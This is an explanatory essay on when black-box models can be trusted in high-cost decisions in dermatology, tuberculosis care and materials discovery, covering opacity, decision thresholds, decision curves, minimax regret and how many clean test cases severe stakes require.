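# Black-box models in high-cost decisions: how to decide when the stakes are too high, in medicine and materials science

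## What a black-box model is and what makes a decision high-cost

A black-box model is a computer model that makes predictions in a way people cannot follow. Most are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a mathematical function to past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals and materials laboratories use these models and have to decide when a prediction is good enough to act on, even though they cannot check the reasons for it.

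A dermatologist might photograph a mole and run the picture through a neural network, a layered function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network may well be right more often than the dermatologist. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) points out that such systems don't explain why they classify one skin lesion as malignant and another as benign. If the network wrongly classifies the mole as benign, the patient goes home with a growing cancer.

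A chemist choosing which new compound to make has a similar problem. *Predicting the synthesizability of crystalline inorganic materials* reports that SynthNN, a neural network that estimates from a chemical formula alone whether a compound can be made, beat all 20 specialists in a contest. Its precision, the share of its picks that were right, was 1.5 times that of the best human. SynthNN gives no chemical reason for its picks, and a wrong pick can lead to months of failed syntheses.

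### Where the opacity comes from

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates these two causes and notes that some models have both. Outsiders can probe a complicated model if its variables and mathematical form are public, but they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Rudin's example of a secret but simple model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it.

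A buyer can, at least in principle, negotiate away secrecy but not complexity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) draws much the same distinction, based on who lacks an understanding of the system. "Shallow" opacity affects users and the people whom the data describe, while "standard" opacity also affects the experts.

Secrecy can still do a lot of harm. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air "good" while people were finding ash on their cars, and Rudin comments that outsiders will never learn why. She also says secrecy gives vendors a bad incentive to make their models complicated, because competitors can easily reverse-engineer a secret model that is too simple.

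Complexity can make a model opaque in two ways. Hatherley and colleagues use the term *inference opacity* when experts cannot tell, on inspection, why a model produces a particular output from a particular input, and *training opacity* when they cannot tell how the training data led to the model's particular weights. Inference opacity comes mainly from size. Every multiplication inside a diagnostic network can be inspected, but nobody can hold its millions of weights in mind. Training opacity arises because the learning process is so sensitive that even the order of the examples can change the result.

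Training can be opaque even though the procedure is textbook material. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. The algorithm repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, but knowing the rule for each nudge is not enough to understand where millions of nudges lead. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) compare training to complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update affects the next, and changes in the data shift the whole path. Even designers with full access to the process face this opacity. Because networks learn through these properties, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much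 opacity would remain after a serious effort to remove it.

Inference opacity is the pressing problem for a dermatologist judging a single mole, while training opacity matters more when the vendor retrains the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the related difficulty of understanding how a changed version reaches its outputs. A clinician who has spent a year learning where a model tends to go wrong can't assume that the updated version will go wrong in the same places.

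### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, so the model is its own explanation. Rudin thinks no single definition can cover every field, but the builder usually constrains the form in some way. The model may use only a handful of variables, its output may have to rise whenever a certain variable rises, or the model may have to obey known physics.

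A post hoc explanation leaves the model a black box and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. The explanation is an approximation and may not match what the model computed. Rudin wants interpretable models used instead wherever the stakes are high, while Hatherley and colleagues hold that an approximation can still help a clinician.

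In practice, models range from readable to opaque, and points scores are among the most readable. Rudin gives one for predicting re-arrest that has five items, of which four add a point and one subtracts a point. The total converts to a risk, from 11.9% at −1 to 95.3% at 4. Medicine has hundreds of these scores. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) includes the ATRIA score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, is about as easy to read. The one in the same paper predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes and otherwise branches on age.

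Whether a model is a black box depends on its size as well as its type. A decision tree with thousands of branches is as unreadable as a neural network. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and even if a person can read each tree, the average of several hundred is hard to follow. Hatherley and colleagues count random forests as black boxes, while some philosophers consider small ones transparent.

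Image networks are usually quite opaque. Rudin describes a variant that compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training images (the head or throat of a particular sparrow, say) and adds up the similarities to classify the photograph. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from. A user can see which patches contributed to the classification, although the network still learns its own measure of similarity.

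Materials scientists use neural interatomic potentials, networks that estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) applies one called CHGNet to 2,673 hypothetical oxides. Nobody can interpret its weights either, but its output is a physical quantity. Unlike the dermatologist, materials scientists can therefore check the output with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation.

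Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are among the most opaque models. They have billions of weights, too many for a person to follow, and many vendors also keep those weights secret. A language model will give fluent reasons for its answer on request, but the same network generates those reasons, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer.

### Counting the errors

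A model that sorts cases into yes and no can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a case (a false negative). Here are invented counts for 1,000 moles, 20 of which are melanomas:

| | Melanoma | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the mole | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Model clears the mole | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the model finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it clears, here 882 of 980, also 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, here only 18 of 116, or about 16%. It is low because melanomas are rare in this group, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than correct detections. Overall accuracy is 90%, but a model that cleared every mole would be 98% accurate and find no melanomas.

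A high overall score can also hide poor predictions for rare cases in real materials data. In *Reliable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Accelerated Material Discovery*, Kailkhura, Gallagher and colleagues (2019) predicted the band gaps of 228,573 compounds. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can move freely, and it is zero in a conductor. About 94% of the compounds fell into the zero-gap class. A conventional model scored an R² of 0.89 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the 1% of compounds with the widest gaps, R² was −0.13, which is worse than guessing the average of that group. The search for solar cell materials falls within that 1%, because solar cells need gaps of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 electronvolts.

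Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no. A probability is *calibrated* if it matches how often the event occurs. For example, of all the moles given a 10% chance of melanoma, one in ten should be melanoma. A model can have good sensitivity and specificity and still be poorly calibrated. Kailkhura and colleagues list three compounds that their classifier wrongly classified as conductors with a confidence of 0.998 or 0.999. One of them, an oxide of sodium and germanium, has a calculated gap of 4.63 electronvolts, which is far too large for a conductor. For rhodium, which is a conductor, the confidence was also 0.999. Four compounds are far too few to measure calibration, but they show that a confidence close to 1 doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

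### What makes an error severe

A decision is high-cost when one wrong answer does severe harm. Severity depends partly on the size of the harm and partly on whether it can be undone. A death is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and the biopsy wound heals, whereas a melanoma that has spread may be incurable. In materials science, a chemist who loses some weeks to a failed synthesis can try something else, but there is no second try when a component breaks in service.

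It also matters who bears the consequences of an error. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. Rudin assumes a 1% rate of typing errors and concludes that more than half of all forms would contain at least one. (For 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.) A prisoner may serve extra years because of such an error, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. When a model fails in a research laboratory, the people who chose it mostly waste their own time and money. That is a reason to let them take more risk, until the material goes into something that other people's safety depends on.

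Severe errors are often hard to describe and even harder to put a price on. They may be so rare that a test on a few hundred cases contains none. They may take years to appear, as when a mole judged harmless causes illness two years later or an alloy cracks after ten. Good test results can also hide severe errors. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the lungs. If the sickest patients tend to get the portable machine, this shortcut improves the test score but stops working when a hospital changes its equipment.

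When a model rejects a compound that would have worked, no one makes it, so no one discovers the error. Researchers also rarely publish failed syntheses. In SynthNN's contest, entrants had to find nine known compounds among 100 formulas. The other 91 formulas were computer-generated, and some of them might be makeable. SynthNN found six of the nine. Schlesinger and colleagues examined SynthNN and three similar models, whose developers report sensitivities of about 80 to 90%. There is no trustworthy figure for the models' specificity, because there is no large record of failures.

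As a substitute, Schlesinger and colleagues used thermodynamic stability. About 60% of their 2,673 hypothetical oxides were so unstable in theory (more than 100 millielectronvolts per atom above the most stable alternative) that synthesis looked unlikely, and the four models generally overestimated the chances of synthesis. The measure is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because chemists can make some materials beyond that limit, but it is still better evidence about false alarms than the sensitivities are.

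Even if a clinic records every error, it may not be able to measure the harms and benefits on the same scale. The network might save each dermatologist an hour a day, but the data don't show how many saved hours make up for one missed melanoma. People can make that judgment, and they do so implicitly whenever they set a budget.

The stakes are much lower in product recommendation, one of the commercial successes that Kailkhura and colleagues contrast with materials science. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses a sale. It finds out almost at once, because the customer doesn't click, and it can repeat the experiment on a million other customers by the evening. The shop bears most of the loss, and average performance is a sensible measure because many good recommendations make up for a bad one. Under these conditions, the business can run safely without anyone understanding the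 model.

For the mole or the compound, someone has to choose whether to reject the model, restrict it or use it. Restricting could mean that the network only decides which photographs the dermatologist looks at first, while she still looks at all of them. It is still disputed whether proven accuracy alone can justify going further. Any of these choices has to be compared with what would happen without the model: relying on the dermatologist's own judgement, an older points score, a physical calculation, or nothing at all. These alternatives also lead to errors. If the network misses 2 melanomas in 20 and the clinic without it misses 4, rejecting the network denies two patients an early diagnosis. The alternative is not always transparent either. Hatherley and colleagues observe that the explanations human experts give often fail to match how they reached their judgements, so the dermatologist's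 accuracy needs a table of counts too.

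## Writing down the errors and what they cost

The first step comes before any accuracy figure. Someone writes down what people would do with the model's output and what happens when that output is wrong. One page is usually enough. It needs the action that a positive output triggers, the alternative to using the model, each error, who bears it, and whether anyone can undo it. For the mole and the new compound, the page might look like this:

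| | Mole | New compound |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Biopsy the moles that the network flags | Try to make the compounds that the model picks |
| Alternative | The dermatologist judges by eye | The chemist chooses from experience |
| False positive | Biopsy of a benign mole | Months spent on a failed synthesis |
| Who bears it | The patient | The laboratory |
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly, since the wound heals | The time is gone, but the chemist can try something else |
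| False negative | A melanoma keeps growing | Nobody makes a useful compound |
| Who bears it | The patient | The laboratory and the compound's would-be users |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often not | Yes, if someone tries it later |

The action needs the most care, because the harm from an error depends on what people do with the model's output. If a flagged mole leads to a biopsy, a false positive leaves the patient with a small wound and some anxious days. It would do far more harm if a hospital let the same network decide who gets major surgery.

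The loss from an error is also measured against what would have happened without it. A patient whose melanoma is missed loses whatever timely treatment would have saved. That may be the rest of her life, or very little if the cancer had already spread.

### From two costs to one threshold

Let H be the harm of acting when it wasn't needed and B the benefit of acting when it was. If a patient has the disease with probability p, acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. Acting is the better choice when

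pB ≥ (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p ≥ H/(H + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the benefit of removing a melanoma (B) is nine times the harm of a needless biopsy (H), the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so setting the threshold requires judging how many needless biopsies one melanoma found early is worth, without assigning a monetary value to a life.

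*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) credits the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with first deriving the formula in 1975. Computer scientists arrived at the same formula in 2001 under the name "cost-sensitive learning".

B depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a stroke or serious bleed in 1% of the people who take it. If those side effects are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A better treatment therefore justifies acting on lower predicted risks, even if the model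 hasn't improved.

The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the ratio of benefit to harm it implies. An American breast cancer guideline cited by Dominitz and Manski recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk exceeds 1.66%. Accepting that threshold means treating the benefit to a woman who would have developed cancer as about 59 times the harm to one who wouldn't. In materials screening, *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows for 65 models that a fixed cut-off on predicted stability also contains an unstated assumption about the cost of failed attempts.

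Software often picks the threshold on statistical grounds instead, commonly by maximising the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects this practice because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine. Maximising the index also amounts to assuming that the best threshold equals the share of patients who have the disease. A developer who tunes a cancer model this way has decided how bad a missed cancer is relative to a false alarm, probably without noticing.

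The threshold only works if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients would stay in the same order, so the usual measure of ranking wouldn't change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4%, and he would not have a biopsy. Dominitz and Manski add that if a model has the wrong mathematical form, the best threshold for true probabilities may not be the best one for the model's estimates.

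### Deciding whether to run the model at all

A doctor can often run a test first and act on the result. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this case in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat straight away. The test is worth doing only between the two. For a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the thresholds are

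testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp·H / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B].

A black-box model is a test in this sense. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and B is nine times H, so that the treatment threshold is 10%. The testing threshold is then 1.2% and the test-treatment threshold is 50%. If a patient's risk before the model is run is 1%, a positive output raises it to only about 8%, which is still too low for treatment. If the risk is 60%, a negative output lowers it to only about 14%, and the doctor should treat anyway. In both cases the output can't change what she does, so there is no reason to run the model, even if it is transparent.

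These formulas assume that the test is free and harmless and that its sensitivity and specificity are fixed. A risky or expensive test is worth doing over a narrower range of prior risk than the formulas give. Most models output a number, so the user can change the sensitivity and specificity by moving the cut-off to suit the patient's prior risk. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this flexibility makes testing look less worthwhile than it is.

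### How far apart stated and calculated costs can be

Tuberculosis is a good test of whether doctors can say how bad each error is, because they often have to treat before the diagnosis is certain. In their review *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found five studies that had estimated the treatment threshold. When researchers calculated it from the harms of the disease and of the drugs, it was usually about 2–3%. When they asked clinicians directly, most said they wouldn't treat below a 20–50% probability of disease. A threshold of 2.5% implies that leaving tuberculosis untreated is 39 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, while a threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad.

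The clinicians' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks into a decision. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors count a death caused by an unnecessary drug as worse than a death from a disease they left untreated. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, allowing for regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the same group gave intuitively. The calculation may also leave out things that doctors are right to consider, such as an overstretched clinic.

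The threshold also depends heavily on the patient. A South African study gave clinicians hypothetical patients who had HIV and possibly tuberculosis. The treatment threshold for an inpatient was 79.6% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if unstable. A model with one cut-off for the whole ward would be badly wrong for one of these groups.

There is no agreed way to measure the treatment threshold, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. It makes sense to estimate the ratio both by asking people and by calculating it, and to treat the gap between the two answers as the range of uncertainty. People also disagree about whose ratio should count.

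### Net benefit and decision curves

The same threshold can be used to score a model. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For n patients and a threshold t, with TP ill patients correctly flagged and FP false alarms,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as cases found. At a threshold of 10%, the harm of nine false alarms equals the benefit of finding one case. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

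*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) applies this to an invented group of 100 men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have an aggressive tumour. If doctors biopsy everyone, they find all 25 tumours and do 75 needless biopsies. If they biopsy only the men who test positive for a second blood marker, they do 50 needless biopsies but find only 22 of the tumours. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of biopsying everyone is 25% − 75%/9, or 16.7%. The net benefit of using the marker is 22% − 50%/9, or 16.4%. Doctors with that threshold should therefore ignore the marker, even though it would spare 25 men a needless biopsy.

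At a threshold of 20%, the marker does better, at 9.5% against 6.25%. The two options are equal when missing three tumours is as bad as doing 25 needless biopsies, which works out to 8.3 biopsies per tumour, or a threshold of about 11%.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each model, one for treating everyone and one for treating no one. People don't have to agree on an exact threshold, only on a plausible range. In the 2016 paper, a urologist explains a range of 5% to 20%. He wouldn't want anyone to have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies lead to an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. If one model has the highest line across the whole range, any remaining disagreement about how bad each error is doesn't affect the choice.

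Net benefit is an average over patients, which is a limitation when severe failures are the main worry. Every missed case counts the same, whether it delays treatment by a month or kills the patient. If one false alarm in a thousand leads to a fatal operation, H has to include that death from the start, because the formula won't reveal it. A curve drawn from the data used to build the model will also make the model look better than it is. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, note that a model built from 20 columns of random numbers on 500 patients, 50 of them with the disease, will typically appear to have some predictive power.

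### Choosing when nobody can state the costs

In this invented example, a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a serious disease, and can use either a black-box model or a simple points score.

| | Black box | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94% |
| Ill patients found | 90 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | 594 |

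Checking for dominance first can rule out some options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however serious each type of error turns out to be, and better in at least one case. For example, a third model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be ruled out, because it would find no more cases than the simple model and raise 396 more false alarms. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Choosing among the remaining options is harder. Here neither the black box nor the simple model dominates, since one finds more cases and the other raises fewer false alarms.

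The next step is to work out the break-even cost ratio, which doesn't require anyone to judge how bad each error is. The black box finds 10 more cases and raises 396 more false alarms, so the two models come out equal if one missed case is as bad as 39.6 false alarms. This corresponds to a threshold of about 2.5%. The hospital can then ask its doctors and patients whether a missed case is more or less than 40 times as bad as a false alarm, which is much easier to answer than what the exact ratio should be. Most people would probably say more if a false alarm means a second blood test, but many would say less if it means an operation under general anaesthetic.

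Suppose they can't agree even on that, and the only range everyone accepts runs from 10 to 200 false alarms per missed case. The hospital could assign probabilities to the ratios in this range and minimise the average loss, but it would need a basis for those probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes two criteria that don't require probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances.

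The table gives the total cost of each option, counting a false alarm as 1, with the two default options included:

| | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 200 to 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1,090 | 2,990 | 296 |
| Simple model | 794 | 4,594 | 1,604 |
| Treat nobody | 1,000 | 20,000 | 17,010 |
| Treat everybody | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,106 |

At 10 to 1, the simple model has the lowest cost, while the black box costs 296 more and is worse than treating nobody. At 200 to 1, the black box has the lowest cost and the simple model costs 1,604 more. Minimax regret therefore favours the black box. Maximin also favours it, because its worst-case cost of 2,990 is the lowest of the four, but the two criteria often disagree.

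Minimax regret depends only on the extremes of the range, so a carelessly chosen extreme can determine the result. In this example, the upper end could be anything from about 70 to 1,800 and the black box would still be the choice. Before relying on the result, the hospital should check how far the extremes can move without changing it.

The method also works when the costs are known but a patient's risk isn't. Dominitz and Manski show that the doctor should treat if the midpoint of the patient's possible range of risk is above the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and the risk is between 2% and 30%, the midpoint is 16%, so she should treat. This rule assumes that similar patients all get the same care. If she can treat some of them and watch the others, she should split the group under minimax regret, which limits the damage from either mistake.

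### Losses with no credible upper limit

The figure of 200 was an assumption. For some errors, such as those involving a new alloy in an aircraft part, nobody can defend any upper limit, and most of these methods then start to fail.

If a loss has no limit, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else in an average cost, and the answer then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate. Maximin cannot rank two options that could both end in the same catastrophe, even if one is a thousand times more likely to do so. Minimax regret tends to favour the extreme option. In the screening example, once a missed case may be worse than about 1,800 false alarms, treating all 10,000 patients gives the smallest worst regret, although 9,900 of them are healthy. That might be acceptable if the treatment were a vitamin pill, but it would be absurd for chemotherapy. The calculation would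 also be wrong, because needless chemotherapy can kill and its harm has no obvious upper limit either.

The break-even ratio is the measure least affected by uncertainty about the exact costs. If everyone agrees that a missed case is worse than 40 false alarms, the black box beats the simple model whether the true figure is 50 or 50 million. A lower limit is enough, and people can often agree on one. The ratio only ranks the two models and doesn't show that either is acceptable.

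### Precaution and its costs

Another response to an unlimited loss is to reject the black box without calculating. Rudin and Carlson come close to this position. They write that even one false negative or false positive "could be too many" in high-stakes decisions, and that black boxes should not be used for such decisions unless absolutely necessary, which they doubt is ever the case.

This caution is reasonable because a hospital that waits can still adopt the model next year, but a death caused by an error can't be reversed. A model's blind spot also harms patients in every hospital that bought it, while a dermatologist's harms only her own patients. Finally, a rule against black boxes puts the burden of proof on the vendor, who has the most data and the strongest motive to be optimistic.

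Taken literally, though, "one error is too many" also rules out every alternative. In the screening example, the simple model misses 20 ill patients and treating nobody misses all 100. A hospital that rejects the black box because it misses 10, and uses the simple model instead, accepts 10 more missed cases. These are easy to overlook because no inquest will trace a death to software that the hospital didn't buy.

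Tuberculosis shows how harmful it can be to withhold treatment. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% chance of having the disease, which is often fatal. Doctors who wait for a 20% probability will treat none of them, leaving about ten sick people untreated. At the calculated threshold of 2–3%, they would treat all 100, and about 90 would take drugs they didn't need. It is debatable which threshold is better, but treating no one is hardly cautious for the ten who are ill.

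This reply has less force against Rudin and Carlson than it first appears. They want hospitals to use an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and if one exists, refusing the black box causes no extra deaths. The dispute is about cases like the example, where the interpretable model is less accurate. Refusal makes least sense where people are already dying under the alternative, and most sense where the alternative is tolerable and waiting does little harm. An engineer, for instance, can keep using the old alloy for another five years while tests on the new one continue.

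### Doubt about the error rates

So far the example has treated the error rates as known and only the costs as uncertain. But the black box's 90% sensitivity comes from tests on particular patients, perhaps at another hospital with different scanners. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and the cases it is used on. Suppose shift could cut the black box's sensitivity to 60% but leave the simple model's at 80%. This assumption favors the simple model.

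In the bad case, the black box misses 40 patients instead of 10. That is 20 more than the simple model misses, and it also raises 396 more false alarms, so the simple model is better at any cost ratio. At 200 to 1, the black box's regret is 20 × 200 + 396, or 4,396. The simple model's largest regret is still 1,604, which arises if the shift never happens, so minimax regret now favours the simple model.

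The black box stayed ahead across a twentyfold range of costs, but doubt about a single error rate was enough to reverse the choice. The choice reverses if the black box's sensitivity might fall below about 74%, even if it would not fall as far as 60%. A hospital with a limited budget may therefore learn more by checking the model on its own patients than by further debating the cost of a missed case.

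The result depends just as much on the assumption about the simple model. Shift can affect an interpretable model too, for instance if a laboratory changes how it measures one of the score's items. If each model's sensitivity could independently fall to 60%, the simple model's largest regret would be 5,604, and the black box would again be the better choice. The simple model keeps its advantage only if its sensitivity is sure to stay above about 66%. Being able to read the model may help people judge how likely that is, but it doesn't guarantee that the sensitivity will stay that high.

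Minimax regret also gives the bad case full weight, however far-fetched it is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes multiplying the regret in each possible situation by a weight for how seriously one takes it, which can change the choice. Here the choice changes if the shift gets a weight below about 0.36 and the original case keeps a weight of 1. A hospital willing to use probabilities gets a similar answer. At 200 to 1, the black box has the lower average cost if the chance of the shift is below about 27%. At any ratio below 39.6, the simple model is better whether or not the shift happens.

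## Working out how much testing the stakes demand

A hospital checking a model on its own patients has to decide how many are enough. For severe failures, the number depends on how bad one failure is compared with the benefit of an ordinary use. The hospital may need tens of thousands of cases, and testing even that many proves little if they are the wrong cases.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a network classifies 300 moles without a severe failure. Its failure rate may still be well above zero, because a network that fails on average once in 500 moles would pass this test more often than not.

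If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

For 300 moles the limit is 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations caused no deaths or even no complications. The approximation is good above about 30 cases. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the exact limit after 13,000 clean results as 2.9954/13,000.

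If the test turns up one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and after two failures it is about 6.3/n.

### From the stakes to a number of cases

Let b be what the model gains over the alternative in an ordinary use, and L the cost of a severe failure. Let p now be the excess failure rate, meaning how much more often the model fails severely than the alternative does. The average gain per use is b − pL, so the model is worth using only if p is below b/L. If the alternative never fails severely, a clean test can show this once 3/n is below b/L, which means

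n > 3L/b.

Suppose the network saves a dermatologist five minutes per mole, and the clinic would give up about 830 hours of her time to prevent one missed melanoma. L is then 10,000 times b, and the clinic needs 30,000 test cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total.

The same rule also gives the highest stakes that a given amount of testing can justify. If a vendor has tested a model on 500 cases without a severe failure, the results justify using it only if one severe failure would outweigh fewer than about 167 ordinary gains.

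Misses can be measured by testing the network on melanomas alone. If 2% of the clinic's moles are melanomas, 30,000 moles include 600 melanomas, and those are the only ones the network can miss. A test on 600 melanomas therefore measures misses as well as a test on 30,000 mixed moles, provided the melanomas are the faint, early ones the clinic sees and not textbook examples. It doesn't measure false alarms, which need a separate test if they can also do severe harm.

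A good model can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the acceptable rate, 30,000 cases will produce 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 22%. Even a model whose failure rate is a tenth of the acceptable rate has a 26% chance of at least one failure. Whoever plans the test should budget for more than the minimum number of cases.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest stakes

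Butler and Finelli (1993) described the same problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They treated the software as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking the outputs without looking inside, as a hospital does when it tests a neural network. At that failure rate, one computer would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 computers running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

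The requirement is reasonable because small risks add up over many uses. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The same is true of widely used medical models. A model that reads ten million scans a year, with one severe failure per 10,000 uses, would fail severely about a thousand times a year.

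Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. So after 30,000 clean cases, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 will be clean too. Someone who needs confidence that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must be almost as confident before the test as after it.

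However, Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement falls to 1.3 years. A medical diagnostic network is a system of this kind, since it can classify a day's photographs in seconds. The slow part is finding out the right answers, because each test case needs a biopsy result or years of follow-up.

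Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, describe a similar change in software. Cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the answers it counted as correct could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit for testing, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How far testing can go depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

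A hospital could collect 30,000 cases with reliable diagnoses, though it would be expensive. If L is a million times b, it needs three million cases, which few hospitals could collect. For an aircraft part whose failure could kill hundreds of people, L/b may be far higher, and no test of the model's predictions alone will be large enough.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is little hard evidence of how much good development practice reduces failures. They are replying to engineers who say that requiring such practice is enough when nobody can prove a failure rate. A vendor's track record doesn't help much either. If all anyone knows is that a company's last eight models met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it, which is far below the near-certainty required for a life-critical use.

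### What can stand in for test cases

The rule of 3L/b assumes that the alternative never fails severely, which is often unfair to the model. If the alternative has a severe failure rate of q, the model's rate only has to stay below q + b/L. In the mole example, if the dermatologist misses a melanoma once in 1,000 moles, the number of clean cases needed drops from 30,000 to about 2,700. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a case where a moderately reliable machine could reduce the risk, because human surgeons fail quite often.

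But we rarely know q, because few clinics have followed up thousands of moles that a dermatologist cleared. A record of 300 cleared moles without an error shows only that her error rate is below 1%. It would be equally wrong to assume that she never errs or to invent a high error rate to get the model approved. A comparison needs to treat the dermatologist and the model alike. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers can reach incoherent conclusions if they use the rule of three for one option and another method for the other.

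Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example of this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. The sample is too small to tell the two agents apart, because even if they were equally risky, 167 patients would show no serious reaction about 78% of the time.

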